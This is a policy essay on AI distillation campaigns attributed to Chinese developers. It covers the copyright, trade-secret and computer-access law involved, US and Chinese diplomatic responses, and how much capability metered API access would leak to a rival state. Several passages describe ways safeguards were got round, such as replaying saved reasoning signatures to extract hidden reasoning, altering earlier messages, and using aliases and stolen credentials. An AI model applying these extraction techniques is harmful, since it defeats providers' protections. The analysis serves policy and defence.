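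Copyright is an awkward subject for OpenAI because the *New York Times* sued it in 2023 for training on the newspaper's articles without permission. OpenAI relied on fair use, the doctrine that allows limited use of protected work for purposes such as comment, education or research. Its critics ask why it should then object to DeepSeek training on its models' answers. DeepSeek has a stronger position on payment, because it presumably bought those answers by the token.

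OpenAI's defenders can reply that DeepSeek accepted a contract and then allegedly used aliases to get around it, while a web crawler reads pages that are open to everyone. This is a real difference, although many publishers' websites also have terms that forbid copying. Fair use also depends partly on whether the new product replaces the original in the market. R1 does the same job as o1, and OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT does not do the job of a newspaper. The *Times* disputes that, alleging that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles almost word for word and draw readers away. OpenAI's safety argument, that a student model may lack its teacher's safeguards, doesn't help here because it applies to any capable model without safeguards, however the developer trained it.

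*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) suggests a better reply. A federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. On the same reasoning, the complaint that DeepSeek used false accounts and bypassed safeguards to get the outputs is stronger than the complaint that it learned from them.

The fairness objection would probably not help DeepSeek much in court, since judges generally consider a plaintiff's misconduct only when it concerns the dealings in dispute. It matters more in politics, because an American official who calls distillation theft has to explain why training on newspapers isn't also theft.

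### Trade secrets

US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Taking it is unlawful only if the taker uses improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, is lawful.

OpenAI's final answers are hardly trade secrets, since it sells them to anyone with an account. The hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection. In March 2025, lawyers at Winston & Strawn thought a trade-secret claim unpromising because OpenAI had given no specific evidence that DeepSeek illegally accessed secret data. OpenAI later alleged to Congress that reasoning had been extracted, which is the kind of allegation such a claim needs, but it published no evidence with the statement.

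The main dispute would be over whether tricking a model into revealing its reasoning counts as improper means. OpenAI could point to the aliases, which look like misrepresentation. DeepSeek could answer that it queried a commercial service and studied the outputs, as any firm may study a rival's product. OpenAI would also have to say exactly what the secret was. A single trace that solves a geometry problem isn't worth much, and a court might hesitate to treat millions of such traces as one secret.

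OpenAI might have a stronger case over the July 2026 campaign it linked to Moonshot, because those users allegedly got around encryption. But a trade-secret claim requires that somebody obtained a secret, and those attempts may have failed.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorization, and it lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to look at certain information does not break this law by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who secretly trains a competing model on the answers breaches the contract but probably does not violate the Act.

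The law is more useful against people who return after a provider has shut them out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation because the defendant kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and tried to block its network addresses. If OpenAI told DeepSeek to stay away when it blocked the suspicious accounts, the disguised access that OpenAI alleged in 2026 would resemble that case fairly closely. The use of stolen credentials, which Anthropic found on some accounts, would be a simpler case still if Anthropic could show who used them.

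### A judgment against a company in China

If OpenAI won in an American court on any of these theories, the judgment would be hard to enforce in China, because the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments and Chinese courts have enforced American ones only occasionally. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce, since both countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention. But OpenAI would first have to show that DeepSeek had agreed to arbitrate, and DeepSeek would deny that the accounts were its own. An American court could seize any property DeepSeek had in the United States, but it could not recall the weights of V3 and R1, which people all over the world have downloaded.

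Prosecutors have somewhat more reach, because suspects may travel to countries that will extradite them. Italy arrested Xu Zewei while he was on holiday in Milan and extradited him to the United States, which accuses him of hacking for the group known as Silk Typhoon (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Similar charges might discourage DeepSeek's engineers from travelling abroad, but the company could carry on.

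The same contract clause therefore has different effects in the two countries. An American start-up that trained a chatbot on GPT-4o's answers would risk a lawsuit it could not ignore. DeepSeek risks losing its accounts, but it can try to open others. OpenAI needs Beijing to enforce the clause or Washington to penalize companies that break it.

### Washington's measures since April 2026

In the April 23 White House memorandum NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios said the administration would share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal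 protest to Beijing.

Uren called the promised measures reasonable but thought they were similar to ones that had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He wanted tighter chip controls, which the memorandum left out, possibly because Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in a few weeks. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the policy institute IAPS, also called for linking the measures to chip controls and for specific ways to hold offenders accountable.

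Congress had begun work on a penalty. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted abilities from closed American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would create a public list of attackers. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets.

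Just Security's article defends that discretion. If sanctions were automatic, the president could not offer to withhold them in return for an end to the campaigns. The author also wants the investigation to establish how much each company depends on distillation, because officials would need to know this to set a penalty in proportion to the benefit.

The administration's conduct in June shows a weakness in the argument for discretion, which is that a Chinese developer that escapes sanctions can't tell whether Washington is rewarding its behaviour or protecting a summit. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The main accusation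 against DeepSeek in that report is that it supported China's military and intelligence services, so trade diplomacy came first even on a more serious charge than distillation.

In July, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on July 23 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the U.S. government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

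Another House bill, introduced on October 22, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards against it. The bill sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A definition would still be useful, because without one, sanctions for "distillation" could reach an ordinary customer who labels data with an American model.

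Trump and Xi met again at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. NPR's report, carried by WGCU as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), does not mention distillation. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

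The US government has acted more firmly on chips. In November it put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting AI chips to China, on the Entity List, where the Commerce Department refuses licences by default (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). In early December, congressional leaders cleared three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

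The November rule on overseas data centres applies to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It may hurt distillers badly, but it gives them no reason to stop, because a Chinese company that had never sent a request to Claude would face the same restriction. If anything, a developer short of computing power has more reason to train on answers from other companies' models.

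### Beijing's position

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the security agencies on September 9, calling distillation a neutral technique that model companies use everywhere and saying the accusations lacked evidence and legal basis. It also accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed that they distill Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

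The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies agree. Its complaint about evidence is fair as far as the public record goes. Its charge of a double standard is weaker, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid distillation of their models. An American company can therefore distill R1 with permission and without hiding its identity.

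In Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where the conduct constituted intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. Beijing could keep its word without acting against anyone, because copyright probably doesn't protect the outputs, the trade-secret claim is untested, and breaking a contract is not intellectual-property theft.

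### Awareness and direction

The security agencies said the campaigns were "likely" conducted with the Chinese government's awareness, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). American intelligence analysts normally use that word for a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. ExecutiveGov's summary does not give the agencies' reasons. Since the State Department protested in April and Commerce officials raised the matter in July, Beijing certainly knew of the allegations by September. It is less clear whether it knew of the campaigns while they were being planned, or before the Americans complained.

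Reuters found no Chinese government document that instructs companies to distill American models. One person told Reuters that developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins. If that is accurate, the regulator knows that companies are operating close to that line. It also suggests that the companies were not following orders, since they would have little reason to ask whether the state permitted something it had told them to do. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek sought censorship-safe answers, but this doesn't show whether the state directed the work, because every Chinese chatbot developer has to satisfy the censors.

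Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructs, directs or controls that conduct, but generally not if it merely knows about it. Washington could treat the distillation campaigns as state espionage and answer the Chinese government directly if Beijing had directed them. If Beijing merely knew, Washington can only press it to police its companies, which it has little incentive to do while they benefit from the campaigns.

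The developers' request for guidance may matter more than the diplomatic exchanges. Chinese companies can ignore OpenAI's terms of service, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to follow a Chinese rule against organized collection through false accounts. The ministry could also answer that the practice is acceptable, or not answer at all. It did not respond when Reuters asked.

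## How much would leak if a rival state were offered metered access?

Beijing has little reason to stop its developers from distilling American models unless it gets something in return, and Washington could offer lawful use of those models. Under such a deal, a leading AI state or company would let a rival state use its models through an API. The provider would count the requests and keep the weights on its own servers. In exchange, the rival might promise to police distillation, accept safety inspections or hold back its riskiest AI projects.

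No government has publicly offered a rival state metered access, but in spring 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank apparently pressed Anthropic officials for access to Claude Mythos at an unofficial meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. It had not released the model to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Only 40 American and British institutions had access at the time, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*.

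The two governments have since opened a formal channel, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before its November session, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. Mint's report of his remarks, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, does not mention access to models.

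### Lending the tool and keeping the information

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a name to the idea of letting people use a model without handing it over. Shevlane observed that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which does work, so a developer can let people use the tool and keep the information. He compared this to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen what customers ask for. In his account, someone who hands over information can't take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. An API avoids both problems because the provider can set rules, watch for abuse and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

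Distillation partly undoes this separation. Each answer contains information about the tool, which the customer keeps after the account closes and can sell. Both of Shevlane's drawbacks therefore apply to the answers, though no longer to the weights. Anyone considering an offer would need to estimate how much of the tool a rival could rebuild from the answers.

Writing on sharing AI between states has mostly focused on risks other than capability leaking through an API. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, and money, and note that leading states could make access conditional on following safety protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also sees shared technology as a reason for states behind the frontier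 to sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project with allies. It weighs central API access against giving each member the weights, and notes that running the model locally could be faster and more efficient. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that the gains from advanced AI may be large enough to justify coordinated action by states.

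These proposals would mainly benefit allies and poorer countries. A country with no strong model of its own can't do much with the answers except use them, because distillation needs a capable student model. China has several strong models, so the same API would leak far more capability to China than to most of the countries the proposals cover.

### How an offer differs from what DeepSeek allegedly did

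According to the American accusations, DeepSeek's staff used aliases and routed their requests through outside services. Under a metered-access agreement, the provider would know its customer from the start. It would not have to infer from payment cards or network addresses which company had sent a request, so it would be less likely to blame Alibaba, for example, for someone else's requests. It could log all use under terms that a government had signed. The agreement could also require Beijing to punish misuse, which OpenAI's terms of service can't do.

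An offer is riskier in other respects. A distiller using false accounts has to keep its traffic small enough or varied enough to escape notice, while a government with a signed agreement can send as much as the agreement allows. A state could also collect the answers received by its ministries, hospitals and universities and give them to every developer in the country, whereas Alibaba's collection of Claude's answers presumably stays at Alibaba unless somebody sells it.

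Cutting off a rival state would also have more serious consequences. OpenAI lost some revenue when it blocked the accounts it suspected in the DeepSeek case, but closing a rival government's account would end an international agreement and probably the safety commitments the rival had made in return. The provider's government would therefore be tempted to overlook moderate cheating, much as Washington held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

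The opposite danger is that access disappears for no good reason, as happened in June 2026. The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with added safeguards. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It arrived on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that it believed the same method would work on other public models, which remained on sale.

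The department lifted the order less than three weeks later. The ban had also shut out people defending computer networks in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A member of Singapore's parliament asked what the government would do about further American restrictions and how far behind the frontier it could tolerate being. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that access to frontier models was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research.

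If even a friendly government has to consider that its access could be cut off, a rival will consider it before signing anything. It would place less value on access that could end suddenly, and might demand a guarantee of several years. But cutting off access is also the provider's quickest sanction against distillation, so any guarantee strong enough to make the offer attractive would also make cheating safer. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing, since a powerful state could use access to push a weaker one into policies against its interests, and a rival is likely to see the same danger.

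### What already leaks

The provider should count only the leakage that the offer adds:

added leakage = ability the rival gains with the offer − ability it would gain without it

Lawfare describes a trade that already supplies mainland China with American models. Some of the people in it travel to low-income countries to recruit someone who can pass an identity check in person. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Prices are this low partly because resellers also sell records of the conversations to Chinese developers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Chinese social media immediately filled with users' impressions of it, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*.

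A developer that has already collected millions of exchanges would learn little from another million of the same kind. In the *s1* experiment, training on 59 times as many examples barely raised the student model's score.

Official access would improve the quality of distillers' data more than it would increase the quantity. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that resell restricted models, which it calls shadow APIs, and their deceptive claims about which model is answering. Lawfare also says that some resellers charge for a frontier model and quietly use a cheaper one. A developer who buys their records may unknowingly be training on the outputs of the wrong model. An official API would remove that doubt and spare distillers the interruptions caused by account bans.

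The comparison also depends on how well the provider's other defences work. If Anthropic's October measures work as well as it says, and other American companies match them, the gray market would supply much less than it did, and an official channel would restore more of what the rival had lost. A company that has just spent heavily on safeguards therefore gives up more by offering access than one with poor defences.

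Metered access could also shrink the gray market by drawing honest customers away from resellers. Those customers give the resellers income and conversations to sell, and their requests hide the distillers' requests. But few would switch at list prices, which by Lawfare's figures are three to ten times what they pay now, so the provider or the Chinese state would have to subsidize the service.

### What a million users would send

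Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an offer covers one million people who each make ten requests a day:

1,000,000 users × 10 exchanges = 10 million exchanges a day
16 million ÷ 10 million = 1.6 days

In under two days, this modest service would pass the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February. In just over two weeks, it would pass the 151 million that Anthropic counted for Alibaba between May and July. Most of its million users would be asking about things like homework and spreadsheets, but together they would send more than three times as many exchanges a day as Alibaba's campaign did at its peak, which Anthropic put at nearly 3 million.

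A cap low enough to prevent distillation would make the service pointless. With a limit of 100,000 exchanges a month:

100,000 ÷ (10 exchanges × 30 days) ≈ 330 users

Those 330 users would still receive enough text for a useful training set. Their 100,000 exchanges a month would be a hundred times the number of examples that gave the *s1* student model most of its improvement. After fifteen months the total would reach 1.5 million, the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. To keep the total to 1,000 a month, the provider would have to limit the service to three people.

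Caps on individual users don't help either. If one user in a hundred secretly collected training data at the ordinary rate of ten requests a day, none of them would stand out, but the state would gather 100,000 exchanges a day and pass DeepSeek's February count of 150,000 on the second day.

Price is not much of an obstacle. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, the whole service would cost about $500,000 a day, or $180 million a year, not counting input tokens. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a large state, which would also get to use the service.

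A classifier that examines the text would do better than a cap, but at high volume it would still block many honest requests. Anthropic gives 0.1 percent as the ceiling on its own classifier's false-positive rate. At that rate, a classifier handling 10 million requests a day would block 10,000 honest ones, and the rival's officials could present each blocked request as a breach of the agreement.

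### Limits other than volume

The provider can instead restrict what it sends back. Dennis and colleagues mention applications as an alternative to an API. An API lets the customer's software write the prompts and save the replies. In an application for reading X-rays, the provider writes the prompts and the user sees only a short finding. The rival could still copy the image and the finding, and in the 2023 imitation experiments 6,000 well-chosen answers taught a narrow skill. But the rival would mostly gain the skill that the provider had already decided to share.

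Leakage is hardest to limit with agents, because the record of every command an agent gives passes through the customer's computer and is excellent training material. A provider could run the job on its own servers and return only the finished program, which should teach a student model less because it omits the failed attempts and the diagnosis of what went wrong. But the rival's firms would then have to upload their source code to a foreign company, and many would refuse.

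The provider can also withhold the model's reasoning, as American companies already do, though distillers have found ways around this. Claude's API returns a "signature" that refers to the reasoning without showing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages before the reasoning, a common step in such attacks.

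A rival state might break this safeguard without meaning to distil anything. Beijing would almost certainly want to filter a foreign chatbot's conversations, which means passing them through a gateway it controls. If the gateway rewrote messages to remove forbidden subjects, it would alter the conversation in the way Anthropic now prevents.

A bigger concern is that the gateway could save any conversation it can filter. The rival could promise not to keep the records or train on them, but nobody outside could check. The gateway would collect real questions from doctors, lawyers and engineers, which are better training prompts than most developers can write. Saved conversations from a national service would also lack the repetitive prompts that give distillers away, because users wouldn't know they were helping to train a model.

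If users connected directly to the provider, it could pool their logs, treat the whole country as one customer, and see whether thousands of accounts were working through the same list of mathematics problems. It would still miss users who copied out the answers they received, and the rival would have to accept that a foreign company could read its citizens' conversations. Control of the gateway therefore strongly affects how much leaks, and each side has a good reason to insist on it.

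Offering an older model reduces leakage more reliably than any of these measures, because developers gain little from distilling a model that their own already matches. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with an earlier American model on one index in 93 days, so the best Chinese developers would gain little from a model more than a few months old in the skills that such an index measures. The older model might still be ahead in some specialities.

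A rival state may have reason to pay for access to a slightly old model even if it can build one as good. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so they may not be able to run a model of that quality for millions of people. Selling them access would mainly give them the use of the provider's chips, which transfers almost no ability. But it would let the rival reserve more of its own chips for training, a real disadvantage to the provider that no measure of leakage includes.

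### An estimate by ability

The table applies the earlier estimates of what distillation contributes to a new Chinese model. The middle column shows the share of the improvement that a teacher model's answers could supply, and the last column shows how much official access would add to what the gray market already provides. These are rough judgments, as nobody has tested this.

| Ability | Share a teacher's answers could supply | What an offer would add |
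|---|---|---|
| Writing style and format | Most of it | Almost nothing, as the web is full of examples |
| Mathematics and coding | 10 to 40 percent | Little while the gray market works, more if defences hold |
| Legal writing, customer service, open-ended agent work | Perhaps half or more | The most of any released ability, because real users supply the questions |
| General knowledge from pretraining | A few percent at most | Almost nothing |
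| Abilities found only in unreleased models | None while the models stay closed | A great deal, if the offer includes those models |
| The weights | None | None |

Skills taught in post-training leak most, and general knowledge hardly leaks at all. At ten million exchanges a day and 2,000 tokens an exchange, a rival would need two years to collect as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on, and it could use web pages for free instead.

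The gray market has so far supplied nothing from unreleased models, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its preview version, which the public can't use. Granting the Singapore request would therefore be the most consequential kind of offer. A rival that already obtains Claude Opus through resellers would gain some convenience from a lawful account, but everything it learned from Mythos would be new.

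The claim that a provider can choose what to share is only partly true of dangerous skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at attacking software, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Refusals can protect a particular skill if every available teacher model refuses. But if Anthropic's unpublished research is right, a student model could still gain some of that skill from answers about other subjects.

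Converted into time, the estimates for mathematics and coding earlier put the whole value of distillation at between about three days and seven weeks per release. That range sets the limits for an offer of models already on sale:

- If the gray market still delivers nine-tenths of the benefit, the offer adds between a few hours and five days.
- If it delivers half, the offer adds between a day or two and three and a half weeks.
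- If defences have closed it completely, the offer gives back all of it, up to seven weeks.

The middle case is probably the most accurate for late 2026. Anthropic's safeguards seem to work at least for a while, and Chinese developers have reportedly moved on to OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models. In that case, metered access would add a gain of at most a few weeks per release. The gain could be larger for skills that no program can score, and these limits would not apply to an offer that included unreleased models.

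### Chips, and the age of what leaked

Extracting capabilities through an API takes few advanced chips, although Anthropic argued in February that doing so at scale requires them, and that export controls therefore also limit distillation. The teacher model runs on the provider's chips, and training on its answers takes little compute. At 2,000 tokens each, two passes through the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported would come to 64 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text that V3 processed in pretraining.

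A shortage of chips also limits the gain at other points. A developer needs chips to train the student model, and a larger student usually learns far more from the same answers. Going beyond imitation with reinforcement learning takes more chips. The developer also needs chips to run the model once it has copied a skill, so a country that can serve only a hundred thousand users gains less from a copied programming skill than one that can serve a hundred million.

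Chip supply varies among the Chinese companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad with advanced Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term. If he is right, the answers leaked in 2027 will be used to train base models further behind their teachers than today's. That will limit what the answers can achieve, but it will also leave more capability to copy.

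Leaked capabilities go out of date as labs release new models. Anthropic's latest Opus model was 4.8 in mid-June 2026 and 5.5 by October. DeepSeek reportedly had about six weeks with GPT-6 Astra. If a rival needs that long to train a student model on a teacher's answers, and the teacher is superseded after three or four months, the student is a copy of a current model for about two months. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that answers from the old one had already lost value.

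The length of an agreement therefore matters. As long as access continues and covers new models, the rival can keep replacing stale answers with fresh ones. After a cut-off, the lead it gained shrinks with each American release. The faster the frontier moves, the more a rival loses by being cut off, and the more leverage the provider has to enforce the terms.

Ageing reduces the competitive value of a leak but not its danger. A model that can find a certain type of flaw in hospital software is just as dangerous a year later if the hospitals haven't fixed the flaw, even if American models have improved greatly in the meantime. For dangerous skills, the provider should ask whether the world's defences will have caught up by the time the rival's student models have learned those skills, however large the provider's own lead is.

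### What the provider would learn

Information also flows the other way, because whoever runs the model can read the requests. This happened by accident in 2026, through requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude. According to Anthropic, one Kimi user with likely links to the Chinese army uploaded footage from cameras around Chengdu, including some outside army facilities, and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed working passwords for several major Chinese firms. Requests DeepSeek relayed included the specifications and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme, and a tool that compares people's movements with police records by national ID number.

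Anthropic is the only source for these cases and has not published the material. If its account is accurate, the distillers gave an American company a view of Chinese surveillance that few intelligence agencies could easily have obtained.

An official service would probably produce less of this. The Kimi user thought he was talking to a Chinese model, and nobody in the Chinese army would knowingly send its camera footage to Anthropic. The Chinese government would also keep its most sensitive offices off the service. The service would still reveal broader, duller information, such as which industries were adopting AI, what their engineers found difficult, and which scientific questions universities were pursuing.

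Some people disclose a great deal even when they know who can read what they write. Anthropic describes researchers in regions it doesn't serve who deliberately got around its restrictions to work with Claude on dangerous viruses, including bird flu. In one 30-day check of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. One researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a state programme and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Anthropic says AI companies now see things that governments and international bodies can't, which in biology could give early warning of an accident or a weapon.

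Requests from the rival's own AI developers would be especially informative, as MiniMax's and Alibaba's were for Anthropic. If an agreement required a state to hold back certain AI projects, such requests could help show whether it was complying, though a state that wanted to cheat could do the forbidden work on its own models.

Being able to read the rival's requests is thus useful to the provider, so the rival will try to limit it. Some American services already promise business customers not to store their requests, and one platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide its users' work from Anthropic. A rival state would want the same promise. If the provider agreed, it would lose both the intelligence and the logs it needs to detect distillation. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so Beijing would assume that Washington was reading any requests the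 provider did store.

### Should the provider accept the leakage?

The best argument for accepting this leakage is that capabilities also leak without a lawful service. Chinese developers already obtain answers from every model on public sale, and no defence short of withdrawing the models has stopped them for long. A lawful service would save them at most a few weeks per release on the skills that are easiest to copy, and would give them neither the weights nor the computing power on which general ability mainly depends. In return, the provider's government could get concessions that threats have not won, such as a Chinese rule against organized collection through false accounts. Even a partial rule might prevent more leakage than the service added. China would also have a reason to keep the agreement if its hospitals and offices ran on foreign models, and its own AI companies would have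 fewer customers to fund their research.

However, the estimate of a few weeks comes from experiments on much smaller models and could easily be wrong. The state would also gain again with each release for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so whatever one of them learned could reach everybody, including governments and criminals who had promised nothing. The provider would be accepting an irreversible leak in return for a promise about safety that it may not be able to verify and that could lapse with a change of leadership. Giving a state access because its AI projects are worrying would also show other states how to obtain the same terms.

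The case for offering access is strongest when the model is already on sale and a few months old, its reasoning is hidden, and users connect directly to the provider. The added leakage is then small, and any useful concession from the rival would probably be worth more. The case is much weaker if the rival controls the gateway, because it can then save every conversation without the provider knowing. For an unreleased model with the abilities of Mythos, the leakage would be almost entirely new, and some of it would be dangerous for years. Anthropic was right to refuse the Singapore request, at least while China was offering nothing verifiable in return.
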